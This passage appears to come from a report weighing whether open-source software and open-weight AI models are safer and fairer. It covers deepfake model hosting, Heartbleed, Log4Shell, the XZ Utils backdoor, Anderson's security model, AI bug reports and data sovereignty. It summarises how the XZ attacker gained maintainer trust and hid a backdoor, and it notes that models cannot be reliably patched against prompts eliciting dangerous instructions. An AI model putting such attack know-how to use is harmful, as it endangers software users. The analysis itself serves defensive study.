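Widder and colleagues offer six tentative suggestions. Besides the measures already tried, they propose teaching users what abuse does to its victims, making a project's later uses visible so that its reputation depends on them, and studying ethical licences. They also want hosting platforms to publish clear rules about harmful use and apply them evenly. Tying reputation to later uses may be the most promising idea for projects like this one, whose leaders were very concerned about being associated with pornography,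 but it only works if somebody finds out what users do.

### How responsibility moves along the supply chain

Developers who build only part of a system have a further reason to think that someone else is responsible for harm. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, most from companies and the rest from universities and open-source projects. Such engineers usually combine ready-made modules, add something, and pass the result on to others. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it.

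A researcher who had devised a general way to improve models thought it was no more open to abuse than any other machine learning. One interviewee compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, and said he could not stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. In the middle of the supply chain, an engineer had built a translation demo from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because others had written it, and he left any bias in the translations to the client who would deploy the system. Near the end of the chain, the technical lead of a firm that made virtual-reality software for military clients was glad that program managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

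The inventor of a general method can't foresee every use of it, and a client knows more about its own plans than a supplier does. But when every contributor leaves problems to someone else for reasons like these, nobody addresses the ones that several of them could have reduced. Widder's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares this to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in its subcontractors' sweatshops.

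Most of these engineers worked for companies, so openness is not the root of the problem, but it does seem to make it worse. One interviewee, who was working on an open-source framework that was not yet public, knew its current clients and was confident that none did harm. He expected to lose track of clients after the release, when there might be 10,000. Engineers who knew their customers sometimes did act. One company cancelled a contract after its client used the software in a way that drew widespread criticism. In another, a team disliked a project to track garment workers through fifteen-hour shifts, and gave it such low priority that the client left. An engineer on that team had watched the footage and seen that the system would report workers who were only taking a break. Developers who publish code for strangers to download will rarely see its use in such detail.

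*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard for the people harmed to find out where something went wrong or who has the power to put it right.

### Shared image models and the sites that host them

Image generators have a supply chain of this kind. One company releases an open model, someone else fine-tunes it to depict a particular person, a website hosts the new version, and other people download it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 of these versions tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Almost all were for making realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. Some of the targets were not widely known, including one with fewer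 than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then looked more closely at a set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 of these were for making deepfakes, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they read mentioned the subject's consent.

These figures measure the supply of models, not the number of abusive pictures. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. On Civitai, 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer had explicit tags, but uploaders had good reason to avoid those because the site banned sexual images of real people. The true scale of abuse could be larger, because one downloaded model can produce any number of pictures and many models never appear on a public site. The figures are evidence against the deepfake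 developers' hope that abuse would stay rare because deepfakes were difficult to make. By 2024 making such a model took little expertise and no special hardware, and uploads jumped that August, when a better open image model came out.

Making child sexual abuse imagery is the gravest use of these models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and has it taken down, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic depictions of abuse. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), 3,443 of them were videos, up from 13 in 2024, and girls appeared in 97 per cent of the images where analysts recorded the child's sex. AI material was still a small part of what the IWF dealt with.

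In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the numbers at 6,310 and just over 4,500, counting only still images. The increase is real, but 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined total of images and videos was only 14 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Since videos rose by more than 3,400, still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 in 2024.

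Children are also reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images removed received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing.

None of these counts separates open models from closed ones, and people have made abuse imagery with closed services too. The evidence that open models matter most comes from the offenders' forums that IWF analysts monitor. Offenders there prefer models that run on their own computers, where no company moderates or records what they do. This is a clear case of use harm, and the developer of the original model cannot see or stop it.

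The sites that host adapted models are better placed to respond, because they can see what people upload and delete it. In the period that Hawkins and colleagues studied, the sites used this power selectively. Hugging Face prohibited depictions of people without their consent, yet almost 200 deepfake models were on the site in December 2024, which suggests that it mostly waited for complaints. Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people applied to the displayed sample pictures, and did not clearly cover a model that could produce such images after someone downloaded it. Civitai enforced its rules on children much more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for abuse imagery, and the researchers found no models there for making realistic pictures of minors.

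In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, while payment companies were pressing it over the material it hosted. Those companies had influence that the makers of the original models lacked, because a commercial site needs a way to take its customers' money. But determined offenders can share models without a commercial site. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 models for making abuse imagery on a single dark-web forum, and individuals also pass the files to each other privately, where no host or payment company can intervene.

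According to Free Press Journal, Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one can bring up to five years in prison. The law gives police a reason to act before anyone finds an image, though they still have to find the person who has the model.

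## Does letting everyone inspect software make it safer?

Openness should help most with faults in the code itself, because anyone can look for them. The best-known statement of this idea is in the programmer Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond had run an open-source project, fetchmail, to test what the history of Linux seemed to teach about making software.

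The full rule in *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* is that if a program has enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will soon work out the cause of almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

The claim that open software is safer depends on people actually testing and developing it, which a licence permits but doesn't ensure. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson noted that how far anyone can trust a component depends on how much scrutiny it actually gets. Testing is boring, and volunteers generally fix only the failures that irritate them. A component that does a dull job well can therefore have millions of users even though very few people read its code. Three of the best-known security failures in open-source software began in components like this.

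### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. On 31 December 2011 the project added a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the site's secret encryption keys.

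The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the flaw affected between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. The repair was a simple length check, but nobody reported that it was missing for two years. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, told The Register (2014) that the developer who reviewed it had missed the problem too.

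OpenSSL had few other people to review its code. Krawczyk, writing for Digital Trends, reported that the project's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned the rest of its income from support contracts. It had one full-time worker and a handful of part-timers. Companies could use OpenSSL without paying for its upkeep, so its use grew much faster than the money and staff available to review it.

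Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Codenomicon, a security firm, found it independently on 2 April. Google repaired its own servers the same day Mehta found the flaw, and the network company Cloudflare repaired its servers on 31 March, a day before Google told the OpenSSL team. Both companies could do this because they had the code and the right to change it. Most other users learned of the flaw on 7 April, when OpenSSL announced it.

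Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic records from four sites and found no sign of attacks before the flaw was announced. Attempts began within a day of the announcement and came from almost 700 sources. The 500 most popular sites all installed the fix within 48 hours, but nearly two months later 3 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million still had not. When the researchers wrote to the operators of the remaining servers, patching rose by 47 per cent. Apparently, many operators had needed only a reminder.

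### Log4Shell

Java programs use Log4j to keep a record of their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 a member of the public submitted code for a feature that let a log message fetch data through JNDI, a Java lookup service. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it the next day. Programs often log text that strangers send them, such as a name typed into a form. With this feature, an attacker could send text that made Log4j fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

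The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, lists several warnings about JNDI. Researchers presented ways to abuse it at a large security conference in 2016, and further work followed in 2017 and 2019. But Apache did not receive the report that led to a fix until 24 November 2021, when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba pointed it to the vulnerable code.

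Apache then developed the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. Anyone could see the proposed changes from 29 November and a trial version from 6 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board thinks somebody may have worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm it. Apache brought the official release forward to 10 December, and within days Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

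Closed software has a similar problem, since attackers can take apart an update to see what it repairs. The Board cites a 2022 case in which attackers did this to VMware updates within 48 hours. But VMware's customers could already install the updates, while most Log4j users had nothing to install until 10 December.

The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for one. Apache's developers said that automated testing would have missed it. Free distribution also slowed the cleanup. Apache had no list of users, and many organisations did not know that products they had bought contained Log4j. One American government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Fewer attacks succeeded than many experts had predicted, although the Board expected vulnerable copies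 to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Unlike Heartbleed and Log4Shell, the flaw in XZ Utils was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless contribution in October 2021 and followed it with other useful work. In 2022 other correspondents, probably invented by the attacker, began to complain that the project was too slow and needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a larger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release.

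The backdoor appeared in version 5.6.0, in February 2024. On some Linux systems it interfered with SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers, and let the attacker run commands without logging in. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in compressed test files, which are common in such projects and which people can't read as code. The script that activated it was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

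Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because logins on a test system had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and found a line in the package that was not in the public code. He published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoored versions had spread much beyond trial releases.

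A stranger could gain control of XZ Utils because open-source projects accept help from anyone and this one badly needed it. Openness also made the investigation much easier. Freund could compare the package with the public code, and within days others had used the project's public messages to reconstruct two years of manipulation. But the discovery began with an odd delay that a less curious person might have ignored, and nobody found the backdoor by reading the code. Closed development does not prevent such attacks either. In 2020 attackers planted malicious code in products from SolarWinds, a commercial software company, and reached many of its customers.

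### Anderson's symmetry argument

Famous failures can't show whether open software is safer on average, partly because outsiders can study failures much more easily in open software than in closed software. Anderson instead asked whether access to the code should help attackers or defenders more, and concluded that under certain ideal conditions it helps both equally.

If a bug shows itself on average ε times per hour of testing, the chance that it is still undiscovered after T hours is e^(−εT), so it adds ε × e^(−εT) to the rate at which testers find new bugs. Common bugs add almost nothing by then because testers have already removed them. Extremely rare bugs add little because they hardly ever appear, so most new finds are bugs that show up about once in T hours.

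Anderson then argues that, in a large and well-tested program, the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Adding up the contributions of all the bugs gives

∫ (K/ε) × ε × e^(−εT) dε = K/T,

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. After T hours of testing, bugs therefore turn up at a rate of about K/T per hour, and halving that rate takes as much testing again as everyone has already done. An attacker who searches for H hours, where H is much smaller than T, can expect to find about KH/T bugs.

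If K = 1, the defenders spend T = 10,000 hours looking for bugs and the attacker spends H = 100, the attacker can expect to find 1 × 100/10,000 = 0.01 bugs, which is about one chance in a hundred of finding one. If the developers had kept the source code private from the start, bugs might have been five times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of three to five times for mature systems. At five times, the defenders' 10,000 hours would have achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with the code, so more bugs would remain. But the attacker's 100 hours would have achieved only as much as 20, so the expected number of bugs found would still be 1 × 20/2,000 = 0.01.

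The factor of five cancels only because it applies to both sides. The formula also shows what happens when conditions differ:

| Situation | Defenders' effective hours | Attacker's effective hours | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Closed code, both sides slowed fivefold | 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Open code that attracts twice as much testing | 20,000 | 100 | 0.005 |
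| Open code, but users lack the fixes from the last 5,000 hours | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Closed code, only the attacker slowed | 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 |

Raymond claims, in effect, that open projects get more testing. OpenSSL shows that they may not, since it had very little review for its importance. Slow patching cancels out work that testers have already done. It probably does more harm than the table suggests, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

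The last row, the best case for secrecy, describes a company whose staff do nearly all the testing with access to the source code, while attackers must test without it. Anderson doubted that this situation would last in a large commercial product. A few dozen employees might test the code for a year, but tens of thousands of outside users would then test the program without seeing the code, and their testing would soon outweigh the employees'.

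The theorem that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent of one another, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as it is found. In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson complained that some people had read the theorem as proof that openness makes no difference. He meant it to draw attention to how real systems depart from the ideal.

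Attackers also have an advantage that openness doesn't change. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but will very probably miss the one the attacker found.

### Comparing open and closed software

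Anderson's later paper roughly compares Windows and GNU/Linux in about 2004, when each had around fifty reported security flaws a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if use counts as testing, the formula predicts that it would be 10 to 20 times more reliable, which it clearly wasn't. Anderson inferred that Linux made up for having fewer users with better initial code, more effective testing, or both.

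This evidence is suggestive but weak. The number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look for them and how willing they are to report them, and trivial flaws count the same as disastrous ones. Attackers also had more reason to study Windows, because a successful attack on it gave them access to more computers. Anderson thought a better test would be to follow a program that had split into an open and a closed version, since both would start with the same code.

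The history of cash machines shows the risk of relying on secrecy. Banks protected customers' PINs with specialised processors that few people outside the payment industry had examined in some twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The flaws had gone unreported for so long because few people had looked for them, much as with OpenSSL.

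Closed-source companies can also be slow to fix flaws they know about. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing over which department was to blame. But Anderson acknowledges that paid maintainers are easier to coordinate than volunteers, and may do better once a project is no longer exciting. How well either kind of software is maintained therefore depends heavily on who is responsible for repairs and whether they have the time and motive to make them.

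### AI bug-finding in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of "eyeballs" on open-source code. At first this mostly wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes a polite, confident report about a nonexistent function and an invented crash. At the start of 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send reports like this.

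The reports then improved. By April, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg was saying that curl had stopped receiving worthless reports and that good ones, nearly all about flaws found with AI, were arriving faster than ever. Maintainers of several other projects described the same change. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that the change came in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected users access to models that were much better at finding flaws.

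Some projects still receive worthless reports. A Linux Foundation survey found that large projects were hit hardest and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). On 1 October, Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward scheme for open-source flaws after a sharp rise in invalid reports (TechRadar, *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*). Projects that are famous or pay for reports probably attract more people who submit AI output without checking it.

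But good reports take even longer to handle. Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours or days. Someone has to understand it, reproduce it and decide whether the bug is a security risk, and AI tools are still unreliable for that decision. Fixing the bug is then usually quick, but the reports rarely include a fix. OpenSSL told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. If each took one working day, they would occupy more than three people full-time, and OpenSSL had only one full-time worker when Heartbleed came to light.

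Many of the reports are also duplicates. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Torvalds asking people who report bugs to write a fix as well. It also quotes a respected researcher, Shubham Shah, who no longer wants to send original work to some bug bounty programs because their staff cannot tell it from the other reports. These reports may be driving away some of the most skilled reviewers.

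These duplicates break one of Anderson's assumptions. His model assumes that people find bugs at random from a vast supply, so a defender is unlikely to find the same one as an attacker. If both run the same AI tool, they probably will. This helps projects that fix bugs quickly, because their maintainers can remove the bugs that attackers would have found, but it endangers slow ones. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, says that keeping a flaw secret while preparing a fix has become pointless when anyone with the tool can find it again the next day. In a speech reported by TechRadar, Jamie Thomas of IBM cited data showing that attackers' time to exploit a flaw had fallen from days to as little as 29 minutes.

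AI may also strengthen the case for closed code, because a company can now search its private code thoroughly without hiring many testers (the last row of the table). How much the company gains depends on whether attackers' tools work less well without the source code, and on whether it fixes the flaws it finds.

Some organisations are now trying to supply the missing labour. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects. In July the American government announced Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies and foundations, including IBM, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, announced at least five initiatives of their own within two months. These efforts deal with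 the right problem. Even if the fix is obvious to someone, as Raymond expected, someone also has to check it, release it and persuade people to install it.

### What carries over to AI models

The arguments about open code apply directly to the ordinary software around every AI model. They apply less well to the model's weights, because no reviewer can read through weights to find a missing check.

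People can still test open weights and probe them from the inside. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the report of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, argues that this access makes outside scrutiny more useful. One of its examples is Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model into features a person may be able to interpret. Another is access to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. Evaluators need these to calculate some standard measures of accuracy, and the report notes that some closed services do not supply them.

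They also compare open models to the tools that security specialists use to attack their own systems. The American cybersecurity agency CISA says that most specialists think publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get them anyway. The comparison is reasonable, but those tools help defenders mainly because a defender who finds a flaw can usually fix it.

Flaws in AI models often can't be repaired the way software bugs can. The OpenSSL developers fixed their bug by adding one check, and anyone could confirm that it stopped the attack. But if a tester finds a question that gets a model to give dangerous instructions, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but a slightly different question may still work, and testing can't prove that none will. Releasing an improved version also doesn't replace the copies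 that people have already downloaded.

This undermines Anderson's symmetry, which holds only if defenders remove each bug they find. When they can't, further testing does little to reduce an attacker's chances, while access to the weights still speeds up the attacker's search. Outside testing then mainly helps people learn which uses to avoid and developers learn what to change in the next model.

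## Does openness lead to fairer outcomes?

Anyone may contribute to an open project or use the result. Whether this makes the outcome fair depends on who actually takes part, who benefits, and who bears burdens they didn't agree to. A project can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in the others.

### Who takes part

Open-source communities have fewer formal barriers than most workplaces, yet they have attracted a much smaller share of women. GitHub (2017) surveyed 5,500 randomly chosen users of open-source projects on its site and found that 95 per cent were men, 3 per cent women and 1 per cent non-binary. Women held 21.7 per cent of technical jobs at American technology companies, according to a study cited in International Business Times' *Tech Has A Diversity Problem*. The comparison is rough, because GitHub's respondents came from all over the world and other surveys give different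 figures. A 2013 survey put women's share of open-source developers at 11.2 per cent, which is still only about half their share of technical jobs at the American companies.

In GitHub's survey, women were nearly as likely as men to be very interested in contributing in future (68 against 73 per cent), but much less likely to expect to (45 against 61 per cent). A quarter of the women had encountered language or content that made them feel unwelcome, compared with 15 per cent of the men, and 12 per cent had encountered stereotyping, compared with 2 per cent of the men. Of those who had experienced or witnessed bad behaviour, 21 per cent said they had stopped contributing to a project because of it, and the survey could not reach people who had already left. Leaving can damage a career, since half of contributors said their open-source work had helped them get their current job.

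*Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell and colleagues, 2017) examined whether projects judge women's work differently. The study collected about three million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and took contributors' gender from public profiles on Google's social network. Projects accepted 78.7 per cent of women's proposals and 74.6 per cent of men's. Women's proposals added a median of 29 lines, against 20 for men's, and were slightly less likely to refer to a problem the project had already listed, so women's higher acceptance rate was not due to sending smaller or more obviously needed changes.

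Women lost this advantage when they were new to a project and its owners could see their gender. Among outsiders, the acceptance rate was 12.0 per cent lower for women with an identifiable gender than for women with gender-neutral profiles. For men the difference was 3.8 per cent. But developers who display a name and photograph may differ in other ways from those who don't. Among contributions matched on measures such as size and experience, men's acceptance rate was only 1.2 per cent higher than women's where gender was visible, and about the same where it was not.

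Terrell and colleagues caution that small differences become statistically significant in a sample this large, and that their data cannot prove individual bias. The results are consistent with a modest bias against women whom project owners don't already know. Such a bias cannot explain why so few women take part, because it affects only those who have already submitted something.

Many projects have adopted codes of conduct, which set standards for how contributors treat each other. In a GitHub survey, women valued these codes more than men did, which shows demand for them but not whether they work. Respondents also rated blocking a troublesome user as more effective than enforcement by maintainers. Terrell and colleagues mention codes of conduct as one possible remedy for bias, but say their results don't show which remedies would work. Comparing projects with and without codes wouldn't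 show whether codes work either, since projects that were already welcoming may be keener to adopt one. Others adopt one under pressure, like the deepfake project that needed a code before GitHub would remove its login page.

Openness has widened participation in other ways. Chatham House notes that more than 1,000 researchers helped to build BLOOM. According to Hugging Face (2026), companies' share of model development on its site fell from around 70 per cent before 2022 to about 37 per cent in 2025. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 to 39 per cent, and Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. These figures cover developers' employers and countries, not their gender or income. They also count adapted models the same as models trained from scratch, although a developer who adapts a company's model still depends on that company to release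 the next one.

### Who gains

This dependence is central to *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), a paper in *Nature*. It examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that go into an AI system. Widder, Whittaker and West agree that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but argue that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in the industry.

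Their reason is that a release shares the finished model but not the means of making one. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and huge datasets that people have to select and clean. Few organisations can afford this, and downloading the weights does not help anyone else do it. Serving a large model to many users is expensive too. An earlier version of the paper, *Open (For Business)* (2023), adds that large companies can profit from openness. Outside developers improve a company's tools without pay, and if enough of them do, the company's way of working becomes the standard.

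Chatham House argues the opposite, calling the concentration of power a fundamental risk that only wider access to AI can reduce. Both positions are partly right, because access to a model doesn't bring control over its development. A university that downloads a model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides, but it has no say in how the developer trains its next model or whether that model will be open.

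Lower prices are the clearest benefit of access. Any company may host an open model, so competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many models. Open models there cost about 84 per cent less than closed ones. Closed models scored about 10 per cent higher on standard tests, but open models usually caught up within three to six months.

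Customers still sent 80 per cent of their tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to closed models. Nagle and Yue estimate that users worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. This probably overstates the waste, because the estimate is based only on price and test scores. Customers may also have been paying for reliability, support or a supplier they trusted. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in open models' success.

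Open models have since gained ground quickly among developers who use such services. Open-weight models processed only 7 per cent of tokens on a similar gateway run by Vercel at the end of 2025. Figures for later months are in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls*, Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

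| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | About 20% | About 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 | Vercel | 71% | About 23% |

These shares cover only part of the market. OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of world spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan, and both services attract developers who want to switch easily. Neither covers the subscriptions that most people use to chat with an AI. Counting tokens also gives more weight to models that do long automated jobs. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that American companies' closed models still received the most requests on OpenRouter, even after open models had overtaken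 them in tokens.

Many people quote Mozilla's figures that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4 per cent of the revenue. These numbers come from different periods. According to Shrivastava's account of Mozilla's report, the 4 per cent covers May to September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of usage, while the one-third figure is from late 2025. Mozilla is also a party to this debate. In July it signed an open letter urging the American government not to over-restrict open models, as its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, explains in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). Vercel's figures still support Mozilla's general point that revenue lags well behind use.

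Krikorian treats the gap between use and revenue as what AI companies are competing for. But a small share of revenue isn't necessarily unfair, because much of the money that open developers don't collect stays with their users. Those users include some very large companies. The American telecoms company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). AT&T aims to raise that share to 70 per cent within a year. The payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73 per cent. Savings like these do little to distribute wealth more equally.

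Other benefits reach people whom commercial services neglect. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) describes an example from Mozilla's report: East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava with a model that runs entirely on their own devices. It works in fields with no signal, where they couldn't reach a model on a company's server. Mozilla chose the example to support its case, and one example doesn't show how many farmers benefit.

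Open models also protect users from losing access. On 12 June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to stop providing Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Shrivastava reports that Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, were unavailable for about 20 days. An organisation running an open model would not have lost access, though it would have needed its own computers and staff to maintain them.

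Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that free weights are much less useful to groups that cannot find or afford outside help. Projects using either open or closed models reached production 67 per cent of the time with help from an established supplier, but 33 per cent of the time when an organisation did everything itself. Among small organisations using AI, 53 per cent of those with open models had got them into production, almost the same as the 54 per cent for closed models. Among large ones, the figures were 57 and 73 per cent. Money evidently helps more with closed models, whose suppliers sell support along with access.

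The market has become more competitive, which counts against the strongest reading of the Nature paper. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway halved to about 32 per cent between December 2025 and late 2026, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. But some of the power has moved to other large companies. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' models handled 73 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 3 December. Amazon has released its first open-weight model, and Nvidia is expanding its range. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia makes the chips, so both can profit when customers run a free model. Widder, Whittaker and West describe a similar situation, in which customers have more choice among models but still depend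 on the companies that supply the computing.

Governments can subsidise computing power directly. India has arranged access to more than 38,000 specialised chips at roughly 40 per cent below the market price, according to Shrivastava. Such subsidies make open models more useful to small laboratories, which can then afford to adapt them.

### Who bears the costs without having agreed

Every AI system depends on data from people, many of whom never agreed to its use, including those whose personal details developers scraped from the web. Publishing the data more widely does not fix this and can make it worse. For example, a community might record its elders speaking an endangered language and release the recordings under an open licence. A foreign company could then use them to build a translation service and sell it to the community. The licence gives both the same rights, but only the company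 has the engineers and computers to build such a service.

Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty object to this kind of extraction. They hold that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge. Their objection responds to a long history in which outside researchers often collected such material and gave the community no say in its use. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out an alternative, the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, communities should benefit from their data and have the authority to decide how it is used. Those who use the data should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should put people's rights and well-being first at every stage.

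The alliance wrote the principles to complement an earlier set, FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers how easily people can use the data, and CARE adds who makes decisions about it and who benefits. The recordings in the example could meet every FAIR requirement and still fail the first two CARE principles.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into a licence. It used recordings it gathered from Māori speakers to build speech recognition for the language. Its Kaitiakitanga licence is named after a Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and outsiders must ask permission to use them. In the licence, Te Hiku acknowledges that open source is important but explains that most Māori may lack the resources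 to benefit from it. This applies the Nature paper's argument to a single community. @IT reports that Mozilla's report cites a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, whose licence keeps its data in the community, as an example of what open models make possible. A project can therefore use open models and still restrict access to its data.

The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed for African data, allows wide sharing on terms that depend on the user's circumstances. People in Africa and in developing countries elsewhere get easier terms, while users in richer countries must share benefits with the communities that supplied the data. Ordinary open licences give a student in Lagos the same terms as a large American company, which the researchers considered unfair because the two have such different resources.

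Critics reply that such restrictions fragment the commons, the shared stock of material that anyone can combine and build on. A developer who wants one speech model for twenty African languages may need twenty datasets. If each has its own conditions, the developer must check that they are compatible, and a single incompatible licence could force the project to drop a language. Small groups would suffer most, including researchers from the communities the licences are meant to protect. A large company can collect other recordings from public websites or pay lawyers to negotiate. Terms that depend on where a user lives also break the Open Source Definition's rule against discrimination.

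A shared licence such as Nwulite Obodo would reduce this problem, as common terms do for bans on harmful use, but enforcement would remain a problem. Developers who build on AI models seldom pass on the models' restrictions, and they may be no more careful with restrictions on a dataset. A community that keeps its recordings on its own servers and approves each request has more control than one that publishes them with conditions, but this takes more work and its data will probably be used less.

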